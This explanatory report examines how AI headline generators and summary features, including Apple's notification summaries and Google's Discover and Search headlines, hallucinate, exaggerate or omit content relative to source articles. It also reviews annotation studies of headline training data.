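# Exaggerated headlines and hallucination in text generation: how sensational rewriting distorts source articles

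## What headline generators do and how a headline can depart from its article

A headline generator is a model that writes a headline for an article or rewrites an existing one. People who see the headline on a phone screen or in a news feed and never open the article can't compare the two, so it matters if the headline adds something that isn't in the article or turns a "may" into a "will". Headlines with such errors have already appeared in released products.

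A headline's source article is the text it stands for and the standard for judging it. Researchers describe the gap between the two with terms like hallucination, exaggeration and clickbait. These terms name different faults, and a headline can have one without the others, though everyday speech treats the terms as near synonyms.

### From article to headline

Headline generation is an extreme form of summarisation. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025) defines it as condensing a news article into a single line of text. Google researchers collected more than 11,000 articles with headlines for *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024). The median article had 106 words, and the median headline had seven.

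The model does not choose those seven words all at once. It works from left to right. At each step it computes, for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every token, which may be only a piece of a word), the probability that this word comes next, given the article and the words already written. It selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation. For an article $d$ and a headline of words $w_1$ to $w_T$, the probability of the whole headline is the product of the steps:

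$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid d) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid d, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The words a model chooses early in a headline constrain the words that follow. Suppose it has written "Council" and the two most likely next words are "to" and "axes". If it selects "axes", the headline reports a decision, and later words are unlikely to undo that. A current chat model can draft a headline, check it and try again, but early words still constrain later ones within each draft.

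Traditional training raises the probability a model assigns to headlines or summaries that people wrote, which is not the same as rewarding accuracy. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a text can conflict with its article and still have a fairly high probability. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, where the journalists' sentences often contained true details that were missing from the article. A model trained on such pairs also learns to add details that the article doesn't contain.

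The risks depend on the model's input. In the simplest case the input is the article, which contains everything needed to get the headline right. Other systems rewrite a headline without the article. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, built one that makes neutral headlines more engaging. With its control against clickbait switched on, it rewrote "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says" as "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The new headline drops the sum and the attribution and adds a concern about the cost to taxpayers. The article may or may not have discussed taxpayers, but the system had no way to check from the original headline alone.

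A third kind of system writes one headline for several articles. In *Generating Representative Headlines for News Stories*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2020) grouped three to five articles about the same event and asked human curators for a headline of at most 35 characters, such as "Raptors vs. Bucks" for a set of basketball reports. They then trained models to do the same. They kept the original article titles out of the model's input, partly because those titles raised the risk of clickbait and bias. A headline for several articles can also match one of them but not the rest. In a group of five articles about the Alabama senate's vote for a near-total abortion ban, one was about a Democratic senator who compared the ban to rape. Only that article would support a headline built on the comparison. Gu and colleagues wanted only what the articles share, and the curators wrote the very cautious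 "alabama senate abortion bill".

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A headline is faithful if its source article supports everything in it. It is factual if what it states is true, whether or not the article supports it. The two usually go together, but a headline that accurately repeats a mistake in its article is faithful and false.

Hallucination is content in a generated headline that the source article contradicts or does not support. Shen, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) use the word in this sense in *Why is this misleading?*. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the agency rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination is content the source can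 neither confirm nor refute, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in a summary of an article that never mentions them.

Maynez and colleagues draw the line a little differently, by where the material came from. In one of their articles, Zac Goldsmith had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system called Khan a "former London mayor". This counts as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor are both in the article and the model combined them wrongly, although a strict reader might object that the article merely fails to confirm the claim. Another system produced a politician named "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. The researchers suspected that the first error came from a poor internal representation of the article, and the second from a model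 generating text freely while relying little on the article.

The same article never gives the year of the election, but one model correctly added "2016", as did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, meaning true information that is not in the source. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve the summary and agree with the article and with background knowledge, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. A stricter standard may suit headlines, because readers take a headline as a report of what the article contains, and an editor who checks it against the article cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

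Researchers often use entailment to decide whether an article supports a headline. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically conclude that the second is most likely true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) collects the guidelines that annotators have used to make this judgement. Annotators may use common knowledge, so a text about the president of a country entails that the president is a citizen of that country. Very probable inferences count as entailed, but the answer is "no" if any part of the second text does not follow from the first. One set of guidelines also required annotators to disregard tense, which would be a bad rule for headlines because "closed" and "will close" are different news.

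An article should entail its headline, but the reverse is not required, because the headline would then have to be as long as the article. An entailment test therefore misses almost all omissions, and a headline can pass even if it leaves out the most important thing in the article.

Studies of hallucination do not all measure the same thing. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 evaluations in which people judged machine-written text for hallucination. Most compared the text with its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, 11 left unclear what the judges had compared the text with, and five gave no definition. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

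### Exaggeration, sensational wording and clickbait

An exaggerated headline makes something in the article sound more certain, larger, broader or more important than the article does. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) uses a fairly precise four-step scale for scientific claims: no relationship, a correlation ("X is associated with Y"), a conditional cause ("X might cause Y" in some circumstance) and a plain cause ("X causes Y"). A news report exaggerates a finding if its claim is higher on this scale than the finding itself.

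Headlines written by people also make stronger claims than their articles. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) used a similar five-step scale to grade 176 medical news reports from the website of the German physicians' journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*. One headline stated that fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular disease and death, while the text expressed doubt that fruit alone was responsible. Of the 137 headlines that stated a cause outright, 65 appeared with a text that made a weaker claim. The method somewhat favoured that result, since the raters gave a text with inconsistent statements the weaker of its possible grades. Some headlines were also hard to grade. All three raters read "Coffee drinkers live longer" as a causal claim, but one of the researchers later read it as only an association.

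Sensational wording is chosen to arouse emotion or curiosity, and it may or may not change what a headline claims. In *Te Ahorré Un Click*, Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) discuss a lurid but faithful Spanish-language headline about "the bloody battle for the Sinaloa Cartel". They did not consider "bloody" an exaggeration, since everyone knows what wars between drug traffickers are like.

A clickbait headline is meant to get clicks, often by withholding or overstating what the article contains. Researchers disagree about what defines it. Mordecki and colleagues define clickbait as deliberately leaving out part of the information to make readers curious. By this definition, "Video: Crocodile ate two sharks on an Australian beach" is not clickbait, however startling, because nothing is missing, while a headline that invites readers to find out today's unofficial price of the dollar is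 clickbait, even though the article gives the price. Aperstein and colleagues treat clickbait as a matter of degree. Every headline emphasizes some things and holds others back, and it becomes clickbait when it does either more than the article justifies. If they are right, one can try to adjust a generator to keep both at an acceptable level. Under Mordecki and colleagues' definition, a headline with a deliberate gap stays clickbait even if every word in it is accurate.

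Headlines often open such a gap with a forward reference, a phrase that points to information found only in the article. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017) distinguishes two forms. Discourse deixis, such as "this is why", points to upcoming text. Cataphora uses a word like "he" or "this" for a person or thing that the article identifies later. The paper's example is a headline that begins "This Twitter User Says She Was Suspended".

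A headline has to leave out almost everything, so an omission is not a fault in itself. Mordecki and colleagues judge an omission by what the publication's readers already know and what the news is. In June 2020, "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus" during a PGA Tour tournament was complete without the golfer's name, because the news was that the first such case had occurred. By November, football matches went ahead despite infections. Readers then wanted to know which Real Madrid player was infected, and a headline that withheld the name was clickbait.

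A headline can also mislead by omission, even when every word is accurate and the reader, unlike the reader of a clickbait headline, cannot tell that anything is missing. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as misleading if the headline and picture alone give a substantially different impression of what an event is or implies than the full article does. In the paper's example, the headline and picture suggest a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is about public concern that the operations are too aggressive and affect ordinary immigrants.

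### An invented example: the library vote

In an invented article, a council will vote in March on whether to close two of its nine libraries. The council has not decided yet, and the article contains nothing about how residents feel. Five possible headlines, also invented, depart from the article as follows.

| Headline | Added | Strengthened | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries | Nothing | Nothing | The month |
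| Council axes town's libraries | Nothing separate | A proposal becomes a decision; two libraries become, on the natural reading, all nine | The vote and the numbers |
| Fury as libraries face closure | Public anger | A possible closure sounds close at hand | The vote and the numbers |
| Is this the end for the town's libraries? | Nothing outright | Two libraries become, by suggestion, all nine | The answer, which is no |
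| What the council plans for your library | A hint that the reader's own branch is at risk | A proposal becomes a plan | The closures, the vote and the numbers |

The first headline is a little dull, but it is faithful because the article entails it. Omitting the month matters only if the timing is the news.

"Council axes town's libraries" exaggerates both certainty and scope. It is also an intrinsic hallucination, because the council has not yet voted. The two categories therefore overlap, since a strong enough exaggeration contradicts the article. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, a paper by Google researchers, draws a similar boundary. Its annotators, who all had journalism degrees, were told to count an opinion or rumour reported as fact as a contradiction, not merely as an unsupported statement.

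The problem with "Fury as libraries face closure" is mostly the word "fury", which can be classified only by checking the article. Residents may well be furious, but the article does not support the word. If they are, "fury" is a factual extrinsic hallucination, because it is true but unsupported by the source. If the article had described a shouting match at the town hall, the word would be sensational but faithful. If it had mentioned "some concern", the word would be an exaggeration.

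The question is harder to test because it asserts nothing that the article could entail. One can turn it into a statement, "This may be the end for the town's libraries", but the article supports that for only two of them. A defender could still reply that the headline is only a question, and Chen, Wu and Ku (2023), in *HonestBait*, name this kind of ambiguous wording as an obstacle to judging faithfulness. Mordecki and colleagues don't count a question as clickbait in some cases, such as when the teaser already contains the answer. This headline would probably count as clickbait, since readers have to open the article to learn that seven libraries are safe.

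The headline "What the council plans for your library" contains almost no claim that could be false. "Plans" is slightly too strong for a proposal awaiting a vote, and "your" is wrong for people who use one of the seven other branches. The headline's main fault is that it tells the reader almost nothing, because "what" is a forward reference to the news a headline would normally report. An entailment test would flag little in it.

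Tone is a poor guide to whether or how a headline departs from its article. "Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries" is false, though it is as sober as the first headline in the table.

### Why headlines are especially exposed

A short headline can be faithful to its article, but the words that keep it faithful are also the easiest to cut. In "Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries", "to vote on" marks the closures as undecided, and "two of nine" gives their extent. Cutting those six words leaves "Council closing libraries", which reads like a normal headline but is wrong. The full version has 48 characters, more than the 35 that Gu and colleagues allowed. "Council axes town's libraries" fits easily, though a careful writer could also fit "Vote on closing 2 of 9 libraries".

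Research on other kinds of machine summary has produced similar findings, with some exceptions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) found that when language models compressed companies' financial disclosures, facts that give context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting items, fell from 25% of the facts in one type of source text to 9% in the compressed version. The headline results were usually kept. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, offers an explanation: compression methods have no term for how certain a statement is, so they do not distinguish qualifiers written as ordinary prose from padding. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports more mixed findings. When a model summarised transcripts of Japanese medical videos, the total rate of hedges fell, mostly through the loss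 of conversational hedges, while formal hedges became more frequent.

News reports do not always drop a paper's hedges. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) paired findings in science news with the same findings in the papers' abstracts, and the news versions were on average less certain. That comparison did not look at headlines in particular, where space is tighter. Buhse and colleagues compared headlines with their own texts and found the headline stronger in 68 of 176 cases.

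Quantities are also prone to error because the right number for a headline may not appear in the article. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* lists addition, subtraction and rounding among the operations that a correct headline can require. "Council would keep seven libraries" is faithful to the invented article because nine minus two is seven. A model that gets the subtraction wrong produces a headline that is confident and specific but false.

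*SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (Wasike, 2026) describes two functions of a headline. Its semantic function is to summarise and introduce the main topics of the story, and its pragmatic function is to catch the reader's attention and entice them to read on. When the news is interesting in itself, the two functions hardly conflict, and the crocodile headline serves both. They conflict more when the news is routine. A reader who learns from the headline that the council will vote on two of nine libraries may feel no need to open the article, so a writer who wants clicks has a reason to remove the most informative details.

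Developers now put both jobs into a single instruction. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) prompts its headline generator to write in the style of Upworthy, a website known for curiosity headlines, while staying faithful to the excerpt and inventing nothing. The generator may "withhold a key detail to create curiosity without being misleading", which leaves it to decide which key detail a reader can do without. A model told not to invent facts can still strengthen a claim. To make training examples of clickbait, Aperstein and colleagues told a model to withhold essential details from a headline and add no new facts. It changed "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt limit" to say that the budget chief "reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which presents an expected delay as an established fact.

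## Reports from deployed products: AI-written headlines on phones and in news feeds

Apple and Google have put machine-written headlines on people's phones, beside the names of news organisations that did not write them. Apple shortens the alerts that news apps send. Google writes titles for groups of stories in Discover, its news feed, and has changed some headlines in its search results. Most of what outsiders know about errors in these headlines comes from journalists who noticed them and took screenshots.

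### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can combine several alerts from one app into a single notification on the lock screen. It rewrites each alert as a phrase of a few words and separates the phrases with semicolons. The alert is usually already a headline, and the model shortens it further without using the full article. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, believed that a small model, with about three billion parameters, does this on the phone itself.

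On 21 November 2024 an AI-written summary combined three *New York Times* alerts into "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, who had not been arrested. A journalist at the investigative website ProPublica drew attention to the error with a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify. The *New York Times* declined to comment.

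In December, in the week the feature reached the UK, a summary under the BBC's name included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The notification's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. In January the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* showed the summary beneath an accurate BBC alert, which began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". The model may have wrongly connected the alert's first three words, which name a victim, an act and a suspect without a verb, but this is only a guess. Apple declined to comment at the time.

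Two more errors followed on 3 January 2025, and the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traced both to their source stories. Littler had won his semi-final at the darts world championship, but the summary said he had won the title. He did win the final that evening, but no BBC story supported the claim when the alert appeared. Within hours, some users of the BBC Sport app read that Rafael Nadal, a "Brazilian tennis player", had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story seems to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is openly gay. The same notification correctly described Littler as a finalist who had yet to play.

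| What the newsroom reported | What Apple's summary read | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A court issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest | "Netanyahu arrested" | An arrest warrant became an arrest |
| Mangione, a suspect in a shooting, had an outburst outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | The suspect became the victim |
| Littler won his semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | One match became the whole title |
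| Reis da Silva's openness has had an effect on his sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | A famous player replaced the right one |

Like the invented headline "Council axes town's libraries", the Netanyahu and Littler summaries report something still under way as finished. In the Mangione and Nadal summaries, the model attached a person to the wrong event. By Maynez and colleagues' test, the Mangione error is intrinsic because the BBC's alert included both the name and the shooting. The Nadal error is intrinsic if the alert mentioned him and extrinsic if it did not.

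The BBC complained to Apple in December, and Reporters Without Borders called on the company to remove the feature. In its first reply, on 6 January, Apple pointed out that the feature was optional and still in beta, and promised an update to make clearer which text Apple Intelligence had written. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check each alert. The National Union of Journalists in the UK also wanted the feature removed. Later that month Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reported. It kept the summaries for other apps.

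In July 2025, about half a year after suspending news summaries, Apple restored them in the fourth beta of iOS 26, its next iPhone operating system, and said it had improved them. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), users could now turn summaries on by category, and each news summary appeared in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. Users who turned on the news category also saw a red warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." However, users can verify a summary only by opening the app, which the summaries are meant to make unnecessary.

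Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported new examples of strange summaries from the beta. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that Apple still kept the feature in the finished system, which it released in September 2025.

### Google Discover: from a test to a feature

Discover is a feed of articles and videos that Google picks for each user. On many Android phones it is one swipe from the home screen, and it fills the front page of the Google app. In 2025 Google began showing AI summaries in the feed to users in the United States, with the logos of several publishers in place of a headline. Press Gazette reported that publishers thought this was a test until Google confirmed that it was a launch.

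Hollister (2025), in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*, described a feed in which many stories carried new titles of about four words. Hollister is an editor at The Verge, a technology site whose stories were among those retitled. Some of the new titles were accurate. "Origami model wins prize" correctly describes a story about a 14-year-old whose folded paper can hold 10,000 times its own weight, but it omits the details that made the story interesting.

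The first AI headline Hollister saw was "Steam Machine price revealed". It appeared above an article from the technology site Ars Technica about Valve's gaming computer. The site's own headline said the machine "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one". Valve had not announced a price. The AI headline kept the article's topic but turned a warning about a future price into an announcement of one. It was also clickbait, since it led readers to expect a price that the article could not give.

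Google objects to such headlines when publishers write them. PC Gamer, another affected outlet, described a Google rule against using "release date revealed" in the headline of an article that reveals no release date, and noted that sites that break the rules risk a lower ranking. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* also notes that Discover's guidelines reject clickbait.

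The AI headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels" concerns Qi2, a wireless charging standard, and Google's Pixel phones. The original headline, on the site 9to5Google, began "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" and recommended the "slower" charger instead, because the faster kind does not typically make much difference. The AI headline turned the lack of a benefit into a harm. The word "slower" may have led to the mistake. In the original, it was in quotation marks and described a charger, but the AI headline uses the related verb "slows" with the phones as its object, which leaves it unclear whether the charging or the phone slows down. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* calls the headline "simply false".

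Other headlines lost the words that had limited their claims. Wccftech had reported that an AMD graphics card "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer", based on one week of sales at one shop. The rewritten headline was "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which most people would take to be about speed or the whole market. A Verge story on how Microsoft's developers use AI became "Microsoft developers using AI". That headline is true and would pass an entailment test, but it is hardly news because it omits how they use AI, which was the subject of the story.

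Google told Hollister in December that this was a small interface experiment for some Discover users, and that the design changed "the placement of existing headlines". That does not fit the examples very well. Ars Technica, for instance, had published no headline about a revealed price.

A month later Google gave a different and better account, in which the AI headlines were now a feature. *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) reports spokesperson Jennifer Kutz's explanation that the feature serves topics several websites have covered. The headline for each topic draws on all those sites and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) is very critical of the results but accepts that, strictly speaking, Google is not replacing the titles of single publishers' stories. If so,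 it is fair to compare each headline with the whole group of articles, as it was for the models that Gu and colleagues trained. Even so, some of Google's headlines conflict with the article they link to.

"US reverses foreign drone ban" is the clearest of these. The card linked to a PCMag article in which Jim Fisher asked whether the government had dropped the ban and answered no. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States, had acted against foreign drones. The Department of Commerce had separately proposed restricting imports from the Chinese maker DJI and others. In January 2026 it withdrew that proposal, which had never taken effect, because the FCC's action had made it redundant. The AI headline turned this withdrawal into the reversal of a ban, although Fisher's article warned readers that other outlets' headlines gave the same false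 impression.

Human journalists had already used wording that could easily be misread as "reverses ban." DroneLife (2026) wrote that reports that the government had "dropped a plan to crack down on Chinese drones" were accurate about the Commerce proposal but had confused the drone industry, because they did not signal any change of policy.

Hollister's article leaves out that the FCC did ease its own restriction. Flying's *FCC Partially Reverses Foreign Drone Ban* reports that the commission exempted drones on a list kept by the Pentagon and drones made in the United States with at least 65% domestic content, while DJI's products stayed under the ban. If Google's system had grouped articles about that decision with the others, "US reverses foreign drone ban" exaggerated a real event by omitting that the reversal was partial and excluded DJI. Outsiders can't tell, because nobody has published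 the list of articles behind the card. Either way, a person who tapped through to PCMag found an article that contradicted the headline.

Several other errors that winter seem to have come from mixing up stories rather than shortening them badly. "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" was about a product from the company Leia but linked to an article about a different company, Visual Semiconductor. Another headline was about a graphics chip maker but linked to an article about a memory maker. Other errors involved timing. "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives" appeared in January 2026, more than a year after the device's release. When 9to5Google reported that the navigation app Waze was telling users about "new" features it had announced nearly two years earlier, the AI headline left out the point of the story.

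Hollister saw some improvement between December and January. The worst clickbait had become rarer, and the headlines were no longer limited to about four words. The errors continued, so the tight limit cannot have been their only cause. Hollister also gives an example of a misleading headline written by a human. Discover showed, unchanged, a Screen Rant headline about a free download of the game Star Wars Outlaws, "Available For Less Than 24 Hours". Halfway down, the article revealed that the publisher was giving away a single copy, to a UK resident.

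Google's main argument for keeping the feature is that it "performs well for user satisfaction". The company may well have data for this, and it is reasonable to want a single card for a story that twelve sites have covered. Heise's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) objects that it remains unclear whether and how Google measured satisfaction. Satisfaction is also a limited measure, because a reader who believes a false headline and scrolls on has no reason to complain.

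### The Search experiment and later changes to Discover

In March 2026 The Verge also found altered headlines in Google's ordinary search results. Its article "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" appeared as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". In another article, a writer tried the "cheat on everything" AI tool and found that "it didn't help me cheat on anything". That article appeared as "'Cheat on everything' AI tool".

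Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* notes that the Copilot headline's phrasing appears nowhere in the source article. The second headline uses only words from the original, but it is more misleading because the cut removed the verdict. Heise thought that it now sounded like marketing for the tool. A system can evidently distort an article even when it only copies words.

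Google confirmed the experiment, described it as small and narrow, and said it was meant to match titles better to what people had searched for. It also told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that a language model had generated The Verge's headline from text on the article's page, and that the company had no plans to roll the feature out (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026). 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* quotes Google as saying that any product based on the experiment "would not be using a generative model". Heise searched for both articles from Germany on 22 March and got the original headlines, which is consistent with a small or regional test. Search Engine Journal was wary because Google had also called the Discover headlines a small test about a month before making them a feature, though that precedent is not evidence that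 Google plans to do the same with this experiment.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported in June that Google had begun to replace publishers' links in Discover with AI-written posts about related stories. The replacements were sporadic but had reached the UK. Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the newspaper group Reach, found a post that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. The stories took several angles, but Agius could open only the one from *People*, so a reader could not use the post to check its summary against the other 13.

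In September, Google started testing a "Dive deeper" button, at first on videos. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the button opens a short AI overview of the topic instead of the publisher's page, followed by links to original reporting. In October, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported job listings for teams that would generate AI content for the feed as well as recommend it. Google has meanwhile been tightening what it accepts from others. On 4 December, *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported that Discover now uses some of Search's signals against "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made content.

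According to *Artificial intelligence* (Cousins, 2026), the UK's competition regulator announced in June 2026 that publishers would be able to keep their content out of the AI summaries in Google's search engine. In March, Search Engine Journal found no such option in Google's documentation for the titles in search results.

### Whose headline it appears to be

A wrong headline does more harm when it carries the name of an organisation that people trust. Apple's summaries appeared under the name of the news app, and the BBC complained that the errors seemed to come from within its own app. A small icon marked the notification as a summary, but users had to know what the icon meant. The italics and written label introduced in 2025 are an improvement.

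Google's cards have more clues that a headline is AI-written, though a person has to look for them. An ordinary card in Discover has one outlet's icon and name at the top and a Follow button in the corner. A card with an AI headline has up to three icons, a line such as "Android Authority +11", and no Follow button. The picture comes from the outlet named first. According to Android Authority, tapping the headline opens an AI summary, tapping the line at the top opens a list of the stories with their real headlines, and tapping the picture opens the first outlet's article. Someone who taps the picture therefore goes directly from Google's headline to an article by people who never saw that headline.

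Google discloses AI's role in the card, but readers saw the message "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only after tapping "See more", and Hollister observed that it did not specify which part of the card the AI had generated. The Search experiment had no notice. A person who shares such a headline without opening the article passes on Google's wording with the publisher's name attached.

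The outlets fear for their reputations, with some reason. Berthier called false information under an outlet's name "a blow to the outlet's credibility", and Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter on search for newsrooms, told CJR that people already have many reasons to distrust the news. None of these reports measured whether trust in the BBC or The Verge fell.

### Counting the errors

These cases show that the errors occur in finished products and on serious subjects, but not how often. The people who published them had either looked for mistakes or come across a striking one, and people rarely post screenshots of correct summaries. Four of the 11 items in the Apple notifications described above were wrong, but this isn't an estimate of Apple's error rate, since each of the four notifications became known because one of its items was false.

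Researchers would have had trouble collecting a fair sample of the summaries. The BBC thought most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone combines different alerts. Apple had a button for reporting bad summaries but did not disclose how many reports it had received. The number of people who saw the summaries is also uncertain. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* described the feature as on by default, but three weeks later its *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* called it opt-in.

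The Discover cases come mostly from a few technology sites, which explains why so many of them concern graphics cards and chargers. These sites also have a stake in the matter because they depend on visits from Google, and The Verge's parent company is suing Google over its advertising business, as Hollister discloses. Readers can check the quoted headlines against the articles, but they can't check how the sites chose which headlines to quote.

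For years, Google has used fixed rules to replace page titles in Search with other text from the page. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 titles in which Google had changed 61%, and a later one that put the share at 76%. These figures include changes of any kind, even harmless trims, so they show how common rewriting is but not how much of it misleads.

Audits have measured error rates in AI answers to questions about the news. In one, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. CJR cites an April 2026 *New York Times* report that found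 that one in ten answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, was incorrect.

None of these rates should be applied to headlines. An assistant has to find its sources and write several sentences, any of which may be wrong, whereas a headline generator is given its text and writes only a few words, which should make errors less likely. But a four-word headline usually has no room for qualifiers such as "partly" or "has proposed to", which an answer can include. The audits also apply a different standard. They check whether an answer is factually correct, while the problem with the drone headline was that it did not match its article. Measuring a rate for headlines would require sampling cards or notifications at random, keeping the original text of each, and having people compare the two.

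## Annotated articles and headlines: how often a headline says more than its article

Annotation studies come closer than screenshots to measuring an error rate. Researchers have people read a set of articles and their headlines, then count the headlines that the articles don't support. One of the first such studies looked mainly at headlines written by journalists, because headline generators were trained on them.

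### Unsupported headlines in the training data

*Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) examined the data researchers were then using to train headline generators. The standard English collection was Gigaword, an archive of news articles. Since 2015, researchers had trained models on 3.8 million of its headlines, each paired with only the first sentence of its article. That sentence averaged 31 words, while the whole article averaged 478. A Japanese collection of 1.8 million headlines included the first three sentences of each article, about a quarter of the text, because including full articles would have made it much more expensive to buy.

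Three judges read 1,000 text-headline pairs from Gigaword and 1,000 from JAMUL, a smaller Japanese collection that has the complete articles. They decided whether each text entailed its headline, or marked the pair as unreadable. They accepted "70,000 employees" for a text about 69,700 local people going to work. They rejected "Three foreign boxers join British stable" because the text was about a British promoter signing three title contenders and didn't include where they came from.

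The table gives the share of pairs in which at least two of the three judges found that the text entailed the headline.

| Collection | Opening of the article only | Full article |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (English) | 70.3% | 92.8% |
| JAMUL (Japanese) | 61.4% | 94.2% |

Most of the unsupported content therefore came from pairing headlines with shortened articles. The journalists wrote from the full article and used details from further down, which the researchers who built the collections then cut off. The full article still did not support 7.2% of the English headlines and 5.8% of the Japanese ones.

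Not all of those failures are inventions. Matsumaru and colleagues later trained a program on the 940 English pairs for which at least two judges had chosen the same label, "entail" or "non-entail". The other 60 or so were presumably split or unreadable, but they count as failures in the 70.3% figure. The share of English openings that a majority judged insufficient would then be about 24%, not 30%.

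### How a model learns to add details

Training makes the journalists' headlines more probable by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a headline for its input text $d$:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid d, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This formula doesn't distinguish a word that the text supports from one that the journalist took from a later paragraph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 training texts describe an attack without giving a place, and that 30 of their headlines name one. If the model gives a place name the probability $p$, its penalty over the 100 pairs is $-30\log p - 70\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. A model that gave place names no probability would score far worse. Since the text doesn't contain the right place, the best-scoring model can only favour places that are common in similar stories.

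In one error that Matsumaru and colleagues found, a model was given an article in which suspected Muslim militants shot five men who had formed a patrol group in their village. It generated the headline "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", but the attack had happened in southern Egypt, according to the journalist's headline. UniLM, then the best-scoring model on Gigaword, dated a rise in home sales to November. The article was from August 2009, and the researchers thought the model had inferred the month from a tax credit due to expire "this fall". UniLM also added "the detroit news" to a medical story from Seattle. All three additions are extrinsic hallucinations. Headlines often contain details of this kind, so an editor who only skims the headline has no reason to doubt them.

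Headline generators were usually scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words a generated headline shares with the journalist's. Choosing the model with the highest ROUGE score did little to select for faithfulness to the article. Matsumaru and colleagues compared ROUGE with a rough measure of support, the share of the generated headline's words that also occur in the input. For UniLM's headlines, the correlation between the two was only 0.19. About 9% of the headlines took less than 40% of their words from the input, although some of these were probably legitimate paraphrases.

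### Filtering the pairs and retraining

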